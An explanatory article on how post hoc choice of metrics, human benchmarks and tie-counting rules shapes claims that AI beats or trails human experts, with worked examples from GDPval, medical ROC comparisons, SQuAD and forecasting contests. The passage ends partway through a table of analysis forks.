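# Post hoc metric choice in claims that AI beats or trails human experts

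## What a claim that AI beats or trails experts is made of

Researchers and companies often test an AI system against human experts. To claim that one side did better, they need a metric, a rule that turns answers into a score, and the same answers can favour the AI under one metric and the experts under another. Post hoc metric choice means choosing the metric, or the result to put first, after seeing results that could influence the choice. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters outscored AI bots on 64% of the questions in the spring 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. But the average gap between the two teams was too small to tell them apart, so "professionals beat bots" and "no clear gap between bots and professionals" were both fair headlines.

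### Six choices

A claim that AI beats or trails experts depends on six choices: the test items, the metric, the human benchmark (the human score that the AI's is compared with), the test conditions, the method for combining scores into one, and the rule for declaring a winner. These choices are easy to see in GDPval, a set of office tasks that OpenAI built to compare AI models with working professionals.

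Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, picked their items in steps. They took the sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then the five largely digital occupations in each sector with the biggest total wage bill, and then asked people in those jobs for tasks from their own work. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were. Manual work dropped out, and so did tasks that need proprietary software or conversation with other people. None of this is odd, but another threshold would have produced another test, and the mix of items matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that first round, had a win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks and 46% on PDFs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). (Text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so the file format may not be the cause.)

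The point holds for any benchmark, meaning a set of items with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and treats the items in each as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the builders had used only readily available data. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

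GDPval measures preference. A professional from the relevant occupation ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, weighing style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and GPT-5 for its accuracy, so a metric that ignored formatting might have put GPT-5 first. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time.

The GDPval team required its human experts to have at least four years in the occupation, and they averaged fourteen. Other comparisons use different standards for their human benchmark, sometimes unstated. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a claim of better-than-human image classification that relied on a single human annotator. The result can also depend on which qualified people the AI is compared with. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists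 judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated on 73.4%. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, attribute part of the contradiction between headlines about AI and human ability to differences in which people and tasks studies sample.

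Test conditions are everything in a test besides the items, such as tools, time, instructions and number of attempts. In GDPval, each request came with its full context, which is rare in real work, and the models did worse when the researchers withheld some of it. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its own work thoroughly raised its win rate by five percentage points. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) reports a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and nearly 100% with a custom adapter.

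Evaluators must then reduce many scores to one. GDPval drew three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks and gave each output to three graders, which makes nine comparisons per task. It could instead have kept only the best of the three outputs, taken a majority verdict on each task, or given more weight to longer tasks. The human scores also need a summary statistic, which may differ from the model's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, asks for a justification whenever the human figure is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's.

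The rule for declaring a winner sounds like a formality, but in GDPval it does a good deal of work. The headline figure for Claude Opus 4.1 was 47.6% "wins or ties", which means that graders preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. (Patwardhan and colleagues add that models matched or outperformed the experts in "just over half the tasks", which must rest on some other count or be a slip.) When ties count in the AI's favour, 50% no longer marks equality. Suppose two equally good competitors tie on a share *t* of the tasks. Each wins (1 − *t*)/2 outright, so each scores

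(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2.

If two competitors tie on a fifth of the tasks and split the rest evenly, each can truthfully say that it usually matches or beats the other, because it does so on 60% of the tasks.

OpenAI used the same rule to support a stronger claim in *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, where it wrote that the model "outperforms industry professionals" on GDPval and reported 70.9% wins or ties. Professionals therefore won 29.1% of the comparisons outright. The model won more often than it lost if ties made up less than 41.8% of all comparisons, but it won an outright majority only if they made up less than 20.9%. The claim is very likely true if it means that the model had more wins than losses. The combined figure doesn't show whether the model produced the better work more than half the time, because it doesn't separate wins from ties.

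### What makes a choice post hoc

Having many choices to make is unavoidable and does not by itself cause bias. Bias can arise when the person choosing can already see what result each option would give. A post hoc choice is a decision about the metric, the comparator, the subset of items or the statistical test that someone makes after seeing results that could influence it. A prespecified choice is one the researchers fixed in writing before they saw the relevant results.

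Whether a change of metric is post hoc in the damaging sense depends on what the researchers knew when they made it, and the date of the change is only a rough guide to that. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, describes a trial whose committee changed its main outcome partway through. Fewer patients had died than the planners expected, so the trial would have been too small to detect a difference in deaths alone, and the committee added hospital admissions for heart disease to the outcome. The board that reported the problem had seen only masked data. It knew how many people had died overall but not which treatment was ahead, so nobody could have chosen the new outcome to favour one treatment. The same change would have been damaging if the results for each group had been visible.

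Critics of AI comparisons tend to run together three situations that call for different responses.

Sometimes researchers choose a metric because of the results it gives. For example, a team might score the answers in four ways, find that the AI wins on one, and report only that one as though it had been the plan. Readers don't know about the other three, so they can't correct for them.

More often the team reports several metrics and promotes one to the headline metric, the result that the title, abstract or press release puts first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports three results that could each lead an article. GPT-5.2 exceeded the top-rated human on the aggregate quality of its comments, it matched or exceeded that person on slightly less than half of the papers, and experts found AI comments correct less often than human ones. The paper's takeaway mentions the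 lower correctness alongside the higher aggregate quality, so a careful reader can weigh the results against each other. Choosing the headline metric only after seeing which result is most striking is still post hoc, though full reporting does much to limit the harm.

Critics can also object to a metric that was fixed in advance. Suppose a team commits in writing to exact matching, which gives credit only when an answer agrees with the key, and then finds that the AI trails. Critics reply that the AI knew the answers and lost marks for formatting. They may well be right, since Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 21.1% required output formats that can be a challenge in themselves. This dispute is about construct validity, meaning whether a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and not about post hoc choice, because the team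 chose its metric before seeing the scores. But the critics have seen the scores by the time they propose a replacement, so their choice is post hoc and deserves the same scrutiny as any other post hoc choice.

Two other faults often get the same name. The first is contamination, which occurs when test items appear in a model's training data, so that the model may recall answers instead of working them out. Reusing old material raises the risk, and 38.2% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review drew on earlier benchmarks or human exams. Contamination can inflate a score even when the researchers fixed every detail of the analysis in advance. The second fault is highlighting single examples, such as one brilliant diagnosis or one absurd mistake. A single example involves no metric and is almost no evidence of how often such things happen. However, picking a subset of items after seeing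 the scores and reporting the average on that subset does count as post hoc choice.

### Significance, intervals and primary outcomes

Arguments over these choices use a few statistical terms that people routinely misread. A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were really equal and every other assumption behind the calculation held. For instance, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the Metaculus contest of summer 2026, with a P value of 0.935, so equal teams would show a gap that large or larger about 93.5% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or less.

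A P value is not the probability that the two sides are equal. A small study can miss a big difference, so a large P value doesn't show that they are equal. In a very large study, even a trivial difference can be significant. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a P value also assumes nobody used interim results to decide which analyses to present, which most textbook definitions leave out. Post hoc choice breaks that assumption, so the P value that the software prints no longer has its stated meaning.

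A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes for the gap. If a valid study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. If an AI gets 60 of 100 questions right and a group of experts gets 52 of another 100, the gap is 8 percentage points and the interval runs from about −6 to +22. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest expert lead to a large AI lead, which a reader couldn't tell from "not significant" alone. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of experiments on how people read statistics, found that readers who see intervals are less likely to declare flatly that an effect exists or does not, although many still overstate how certain the interval is. Only 16.0% of benchmark builders in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or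 statistical tests to compare results.

The last two terms, primary and secondary outcome, come from medicine. The primary outcome is the single result that a study names in advance as its main test, and all others are secondary or exploratory. Under CONSORT, the definition for a trial of a depression treatment should specify the rating scale, the time point, whether the analysis uses the final score or the change since the start, and how the results are summarised, for example as an average or as the share of patients whose score fell by half. If any of these is left open, someone can later choose the option that suits them. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide for trial protocols, recommends naming just one primary outcome.

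Naming a primary outcome does not guarantee that researchers will stick to it. A study cited by CONSORT compared 102 trial protocols with the articles that followed and found that 62% of the trials had at least one primary outcome changed, added or dropped. None of the articles mentioned the change. Studies comparing AI with experts often name no primary outcome, so readers have nothing to compare the headline metric with.

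### Both directions, and no bad intent needed

This problem applies equally to claims that AI has lost, though people usually raise it about claims that AI has won. Greenland and colleagues point out that selection can produce a large P value as easily as a small one, so someone hoping to report "no significant advantage for AI" has as much room to pick a result as someone hoping to report a significant one. A sceptic could have led with GDPval's 14% on plain text. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can also mask a model's ability. Cowley and colleagues warn that a comparison can be unfair to humans when a task taxes their memory, or unfair to the machine when humans can draw on experience it lacks.

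A claimant's financial interest is a reason to check the claim carefully. CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials, cites a study of 190 medical trials in which those whose authors had financial ties had about three times the odds of a positive result. It describes a conflict of interest as a risk of influence, not a sign of wrongdoing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about general AI, likewise treats a claimant's control of the benchmark as a governance risk, not as evidence that the result is false. OpenAI built GDPval and sells models that it tests on it, yet the top scorer in the first round came from its competitor Anthropic.

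Ordinary research habits are enough to bias these claims. *Position* (2026), which examines claims that a model is the best in its field, attributes overreading of rankings to practices that the whole research community shares. One such habit is uneven checking. Suppose a team expects its AI to win, but it loses. The team looks into the errors, finds that the scoring script rejected some correct answers, and fixes the script. The fix is legitimate, but if the AI had won, nobody would have checked the script, and any mistakes in the AI's favour would have remained. A team that expected the AI to fail would look for scoring errors if it won, but not if it lost. Both teams could openly report every step they took and still publish opposite verdicts on the same answers.

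## How two sound metrics can name different winners

Two sound metrics can produce different winners because each leaves out some of the information in the answers. Accuracy leaves out confidence, for instance, and a count of items won leaves out the size of each win. If an AI and an expert differ mainly in something that only one metric measures, the winner will depend on the metric.

### Ten forecasts, four metrics

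Suppose an expert and two AI systems forecast ten events, all of which then happen. The expert gives nine of them a 95% chance and the tenth a 5% chance. One AI (AI-75) gives every event a 75% chance, and the other (AI-55) gives every event a 55% chance.

For forecasts like these, accuracy is the share that fall on the right side of 50%. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The expert's Brier score is

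(9 × 0.05² + 0.95²)/10 = 0.0925,

while AI-75 scores 0.25² = 0.0625 and AI-55 scores 0.45² = 0.2025. The log score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In this form lower is better again. The share of items won is the share of events on which one forecaster came closer to the outcome than the other.

| Metric | Expert | AI-75 | AI-55 |
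|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0925 | 0.0625 | 0.2025 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.346 | 0.288 | 0.598 |
| Items won against the expert | – | 1/10 | 1/10 |

AI-75 beats the expert on accuracy, Brier score and log score, yet the expert's forecast was closer on nine of the ten events. The expert's squared error was smaller by 0.06 on each of those nine, or 0.54 in total, but AI-75's was smaller by 0.84 on the tenth. (The Metaculus contest of spring 2026 showed the same pattern.) If the tenth event had not happened, the expert would have had the better Brier score, 0.0025 to AI-75's 0.1125.

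AI-55 wins on accuracy but loses on every other metric. It gave every event a probability only slightly above 50%, and its accuracy would have been the same if it had given them all 99%.

That indifference to confidence is why forecasting researchers distrust accuracy. Consider a forecaster who believes that an event has a 60% chance but states some other probability *q*. The expected Brier score is

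0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*² = 0.24 + (*q* − 0.6)²,

which is lowest when *q* is 0.6, so any departure from the honest number makes the expected score worse. Under accuracy, every number above 50% has the same 60% chance of being right, and the forecaster might as well say 51% or 99%. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability he or she believes. Statisticians call the rule strictly proper if every other number does worse, and that is usually what people mean when they say that accuracy is not proper. The Brier and log scores pass this strict test. Accuracy doesn't, because dishonest numbers can tie with the honest one.

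The share of items won is even worse, because it can reward a false report. Suppose the same forecaster thinks an event is 60% likely and knows that a rival has said 70%. If the forecaster honestly reports 60%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 40% likely. They can raise their chance of winning to 60% by reporting 71%, because they then win if the event happens.

Even two strictly proper rules can rank forecasters differently. If the expert in the example gives the tenth event 1% instead of 5%, and an AI gives every event 65%, the expert wins on the Brier score, 0.100 to 0.123, but the AI wins on the log score, 0.431 to 0.507. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens. Both rules are sound, but they differ in how much more they penalize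 a nearly certain mistake than a fairly confident one.

### Averaging doctors

A doctor reading scans can miss a disease or flag a patient who doesn't have it, so medical studies report two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the doctor flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the doctor clears. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

An AI usually produces a score for each scan, and its users choose the threshold above which a scan counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

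Researchers can draw an ROC curve for a doctor too, if the doctor gives graded ratings. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) uses data from a study in which radiologists rated lesions on mammograms from one to ten. In much of ordinary practice, though, a doctor says yes or no, which gives a single point rather than a curve. To get one human figure to compare with the AI's, researchers often average the doctors' points.

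Take three readers who are equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones but differ in how readily they flag a scan:

| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Reader B | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Reader C | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.81 |

All three readers lie on one ROC curve, but their average lies below it. At a false-positive rate of 0.25, the curve has a sensitivity of about 0.87, six percentage points above the readers' average. ROC curves bulge upwards, so the average of several points on one falls below the curve. (Curves drawn from small samples can have dents, which *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* attributes to chance.) An AI with exactly the same curve as the readers could operate at a false-positive rate of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0.87, and appear to beat the average reader. An AI with a sensitivity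 of 0.84 at the same false-positive rate would also appear to win, although it would be worse than the readers at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) argues that this error is widespread in research on medical AI. It cites a systematic review in which at least 70% of the publications comparing AI with clinicians reported such averages or figures derived from them. The error favours the AI, because the AI is a single system with its own curve and averaging doesn't lower its score.

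Oakden-Rayner and Palmer take their remedy from meta-analysis, where researchers have long combined studies that used the same test at different thresholds. They treat each reader as a small study, fit one curve to all the readers' points, and compare the area under this curve with the area under the AI's. They prefer a random-effects model, which allows for readers who see different cases or who are inconsistent from one reading to the next. Unlike the usual confidence intervals, the resulting interval reflects the number of readers as well as the number of patients, which matters a lot when a study has four readers. The alternative is to have doctors rate every scan on a scale and then average their curves, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that this tests something doctors don't do, since radiologists report whether a lung nodule is there and never score it out of 100.

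The method, which fits a curve to the human experts' results, has been tried on several well-known studies. In a skin-cancer study with 22 dermatologists, the point for the average dermatologist fell below the AI's curve, yet only four of the 22 did worse than that "average". The fitted human curve had an area of 0.97 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the AI. In a study of knee scans, the human and AI areas were close, which agreed with the original finding of no significant difference. For CheXNet, a pneumonia detector tested against four radiologists, the AI stayed ahead by 0.77 to 0.73, but the human interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83, which includes the AI's 0.77, so the original claim of a significant lead looks weak.

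One reasonable objection to this approach is that the simple average describes something real. If a hospital sends each patient to reader A, B or C at random, it will catch 81% of the disease and raise false alarms for 25% of healthy patients. An AI that caught 87% with the same false alarm rate would improve on that service, although so would getting the three doctors to agree on a threshold. The average therefore describes fairly how the department performs now, but it is an unfair measure of its doctors' skill, which is the subject of most headlines about AI and doctors.

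The fitted curve also depends on assumptions, and works best if readers differ mainly in their thresholds. Where no reader operates, the curve's height comes from the statistical model rather than from data, but the area still includes that stretch. Mammography may be a hard case, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer found an unusual spread of readers there, which they suspect is due to clinics monitoring false-positive rates. They also read most of their data points off published charts by eye, and had no confidence interval for the skin-cancer AI's 0.94. I would therefore not read much into a gap of 0.03. The re-analysis is good evidence that the "average dermatologist" was a poor stand-in for dermatologists, but much weaker evidence that dermatologists beat the AI.

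### F1 and the 2018 reading test

The CheXNet team first reported the radiologists' average sensitivity and specificity, then made a different metric, F1, the main one in a later revision. F1 combines recall, which is another name for sensitivity, with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 depends heavily on how common the condition is. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected F1 of a reader who is right about 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. The reader's F1 is 0.90 when half the patients are sick, 0.64 when a tenth are, and 0.15 when one in a hundred is. The reader is equally skilled in all three cases, so comparing an AI's F1 from one hospital with a doctor's from another can be badly misleading.

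Accuracy can mislead when a condition is rare. If one patient in a hundred is sick, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate and beats a human reader who is 90% accurate. But the program finds no cases, so its F1 score is zero and it loses to the reader on that metric.

The winner can also depend on how certain the answer key is. Elangovan and colleagues compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five other radiologists as the key. For detecting medical devices, the three radiologists' F1 was 0.98 where all five reference experts agreed and 0.72 where they split three to two. The models scored higher on the split cases, at about 0.76. But another radiologist would be expected to match a three-to-two key only about 60% of the time, so even an excellent reader loses marks on those cases. Pooling them with the clear ones can hide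 a large human lead. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists led Gemini 3 by only 0.02 overall, but by 0.35 where the key was unanimous.

In January 2018, F1 and exact match, the metric in the headlines, gave different winners on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Exact match gives no credit for a near miss, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "November 1917" and the system answers "in November 1917", exact match gives 0, while F1 gives 0.8 because two of the three words are right and none is missing.

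A model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on exact match and humans scored 82.304, a lead for the model of about 14 questions in 10,000. On F1, the humans led 91.2 to 88.6. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* named exact match as the metric but also quoted Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing on the "milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune's headline, *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), made a stronger claim.

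Taken together, the two scores are more informative than either one. An exact match also earns full marks on F1, so the difference between the scores is the partial credit from all the other questions. On questions where they missed the exact answer, humans earned about half marks:

(91.2 − 82.3)/(100 − 82.3) ≈ 0.50.

The same calculation gives about 0.35 for Alibaba's model. So the people's inexact answers were, on average, closer to the reference than the model's, and some of their "errors" were probably just different choices of where to begin or end the answer.

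Exact match and F1 were both already standard metrics for SQuAD. Systems passed the human score on exact match first, and on F1 later in 2018. When a test has two metrics, the first one on which a system passes the human score makes the news, so the headline tends to come earlier than if everyone had agreed on one metric beforehand. A sceptic can exploit the same freedom by refusing to concede until the AI has won on both.

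### Ties in GDPval

OpenAI combined wins and ties in the 70.9% it reported for GPT-5.2 on GDPval, but an appendix to the announcement gives three separate counts:

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | No ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of comparisons outright, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%. It clearly did better than the professionals overall, but fell just short of a majority of outright wins. "No ties" probably means that graders had to pick a side, and the figures under that label are within a point of what splitting the ties equally would give.

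The choice of count matters more for the apparent speed of progress. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, wins or ties rose by 32 percentage points and clear wins by 14. More than half of the 32-point gain came from ties, which rose from 3% of comparisons to 21%. Perhaps the newer model's work was so close to the professionals' that graders often couldn't choose, or perhaps graders handled ties differently in the two rounds. The gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro, however, is wider on clear wins (10 points) than on wins or ties (3 points).

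Counting ties for the AI makes sense if the question is whether a client could accept its work in place of a professional's, since the client loses nothing in a tie. It makes less sense as support for the word "outperforms". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* used the more careful phrase "matching or exceeding" for a score of 83.0%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons with professionals, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Neither of these two announcements gives clear wins, so the latest clear-win figures from OpenAI's announcements are GPT-5.2's. The missing figure hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which won an outright majority unless ties exceeded 34.9%, far above GPT-5.2's tie rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have needed ties below 17.3% for a majority, which is possible but uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes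 GDPval results, shows the win rate by default and wins plus ties as an option, so the same model can look weaker on its chart than in a company's announcement.

Some newer scores have similar names but measure something different. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, the tester's adaptation of OpenAI's tasks. Elo ratings are calculated from pairwise contests, and on the usual scale a 45-point deficit means winning about 44% of the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, judges compare outputs in pairs and the scale is anchored to another AI model, so GPT-6 Astra's lower score doesn't show whether it beats professionals.

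### When the answer depends on what errors cost

Sometimes the choice of metric makes no difference. If an AI catches more disease than a doctor and raises fewer false alarms on the same patients, it is better however much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and it scores higher on both accuracy and F1. A forecaster who comes closer on every event wins on the Brier score, the log score and the share of items won. For ROC curves, this requires the AI's curve to lie above the human one along its whole length. If the curves cross, the one with the larger area may still be worse at the threshold people will use.

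In other cases somebody has to decide what each error costs. Suppose an AI operates at reader B's point and a doctor at reader A's. The AI finds 25 more of every 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 15 more of every 100 healthy ones. If 1% of patients are sick, then among 10,000 patients the AI finds 25 more cases and raises 1,485 more false alarms, or about 59 for each extra case. The AI is the better choice if a missed case is more than 59 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise the doctor is. If 10% of patients are sick, the break-even figure falls to 5.4. In general, with a share π of patients sick, the more sensitive reader is better when

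cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > [(1 − π)/π] × (extra false-positive rate / extra sensitivity).

The ten forecasts work the same way when people use them to decide whether to buy protection against a $100 loss. Protection that costs $10 is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 10%, and protection that costs $80 when the chance is above 80%. At $10, someone who follows AI-75 buys protection all ten times and spends $100. Someone who follows the expert buys it nine times and suffers one loss, for a total of $190. At $80, the person who follows AI-75 never buys protection and loses $1,000, while the person who follows the expert buys it nine times and suffers one loss, for a total of $820.

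AI-75 is the better guide when protection costs between $5 and $75, and the expert is better between $75 and $95. The Brier score in effect averages performance over every price from $0 to $100, weighting each equally, and AI-75 does better on that average. Accuracy measures performance only at the $50 price. Averaging over all prices makes sense when nobody knows who will use the forecasts, but a user who knows the price should judge the forecasters at that price.

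Patwardhan and colleagues found a larger reversal in GDPval, where GPT-4o finished its tasks 327 times faster than professionals. They then estimated the time for a realistic process, in which a professional spends an average of 109 minutes reviewing the model's work and redoes the task if the work isn't good enough. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so the professional would have to redo most tasks, and the process would run at 0.87 times the speed of the professional working alone. By the same estimate, GPT-5's speed advantage shrank from 90 times to 1.12 times.

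Even this estimate treats all failures as equally bad. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a set of GPT-5's losing outputs, and the most common rating was usable but weaker than the professional's work. Roughly 3% were rated catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A win rate counts a dull report and a dangerous diagnosis as one loss each, and the estimated savings leave out the extra cost of the dangerous one. The severity ratings covered only the model's failures, so they can't show whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes more or less often.

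## Forking paths and the choice of analysis after seeing the data

When valid metrics disagree about whether AI or human experts did better, a team that has seen the scores can determine the winner by choosing the metric. This can happen unintentionally, even if the team runs only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how, using studies from psychology.

A P value describes what chance would produce over many repetitions of a study, each with new data. It therefore depends on what the researchers would have done with data they never saw. If they would have run the same test every time, one repetition in twenty would produce a significant result even when the AI and the experts were equally good. If different data would have led them to a different test, they had more than one way to get a significant result, and the true error rate is higher.

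Suppose a team compares an AI with doctors on common and rare diseases, and the AI does strikingly well on the rare ones. That makes sense to the team, because the AI has read about more rare diseases than any doctor has seen. The team tests the gap on rare diseases and gets a P value of 0.03. But if the AI had done strikingly well on common diseases, that would have made sense too, because it had more examples to learn from, and the team would have tested that gap instead. If the AI and the doctors are equally good on both groups, and the team always tests the group with the more striking gap, it will find a significant difference 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time.

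Gelman and Loken write the data as *y*, the analysis choices as φ and the resulting test as *T*, and they distinguish four procedures. The error rates here are for the two groups of diseases:

| What the team does | Notation | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the only test there is | *T*(*y*) | 5% |
| Picks one test before seeing the data | *T*(*y*; φ) | 5% |
| Lets the data suggest one test and runs only that | *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)) | up to 9.75% |
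| Runs both tests and reports the better result | *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)) | 9.75% |

Gelman and Loken think that researchers mostly follow the third procedure but hear criticism of it as an accusation of the fourth. One of their examples is a study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied that they set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that the hypothesis could have been tested in many different ways. A pattern in pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest.

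Researchers who let the data guide their choice of analysis have to give up the P value. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with their argument that a paper should report what its authors found. The team in the example can report that the AI looked good on rare diseases, and the finding may well be worth a new study. But the team can't claim that such a result would occur only 3% of the time if the AI and the experts were equally good.

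### Three related practices

P-hacking means running several analyses and reporting one that was significant. Hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting an explanation that came from the data as if it were a prediction. Outcome switching means replacing the primary outcome a study named in advance. A team can avoid all three and still have a forking-paths problem. It may have run one analysis, held its hypothesis from the start and had no written plan to depart from.

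In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, an economics student, Michael Wiebe, suggests that one of Gelman and Loken's examples is just multiple testing. Forking paths and multiple testing can have identical error rates, as the table shows, but forking paths are harder to detect. Outcome switching shows up when someone compares the protocol with the article, and p-hacking may leave traces in the code, but forking paths leave no traces because nobody ran the other analyses.

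### How far error rates can rise

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 random datasets for each scenario, with 20 observations in each group and no real difference between groups. They then counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a false positive, meaning P below 0.05.

| Freedom the researcher uses | False positives |
|---|---|
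| A: two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
| B: adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C: adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D: running three conditions and choosing which to compare | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment, run to show that flexible analysis can produce absurd results. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the control group, according to their dates of birth (P = 0.04).

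Two outcome measures give two chances of a false positive whether the study has 20 people or 20,000. The false gaps in the bigger study will be much smaller, though, which helps readers who look at the size of a gap as well as its P value.

### The arithmetic for two equal sides

Suppose an AI and a group of experts are equally good on five independent metrics, so that each metric is a coin toss. The chance that the AI leads on at least one is

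1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

The experts have the same chance. Each side leads on at least one metric about 94% of the time, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can nearly always each report a true result that supports their view.

Requiring statistical significance reduces the risk of a false claim from post hoc metric choice but does not remove it. If the AI and the experts perform equally well, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of favouring the AI and a 2.5% chance of favouring the experts. With ten independent metrics, the chance of at least one significant result for the AI is 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%, and the chance of at least one in either direction is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

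Real metrics are rarely independent, because researchers calculate them from the same answers. An AI that gets lucky on accuracy will probably get lucky on F1 too, so the second metric adds less than a full extra chance of a lucky result, and it adds none if the two always move together. The middle column below assumes that the gaps are normally distributed and that each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

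| If the two sides are equal | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads on at least one of 5 metrics | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| At least one of 10 significant for the AI | 22% | 14% | 2.5% |
| At least one of 10 significant either way | 40% | 29% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.5 also arises when researchers compare several AI models with one group of experts, since the experts' luck affects every comparison. If three models and the experts are equally good and their scores equally noisy, each of the four is equally likely to score highest, so the top-scoring model beats the experts 75% of the time. With ten models, this rises to 91%.

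### Forks in a comparison of AI with people

Comparisons with AI have forks that psychology experiments lack. A modest example might look like this:

| Fork | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | short, detailed, with worked examples | 3 |
| Reasoning effort | medium, high | 2 |
| Attempts | first answer, majority of five | 2 |
| Item filter | all items, no ambiguous items, only items with a unanimous key | 3 |
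| Post-processing | strict format, lenient format | 2 |
| Which model is "the AI" | three current models | 3 |
| How to pool the humans | average, best individual, majority vote | 3 |

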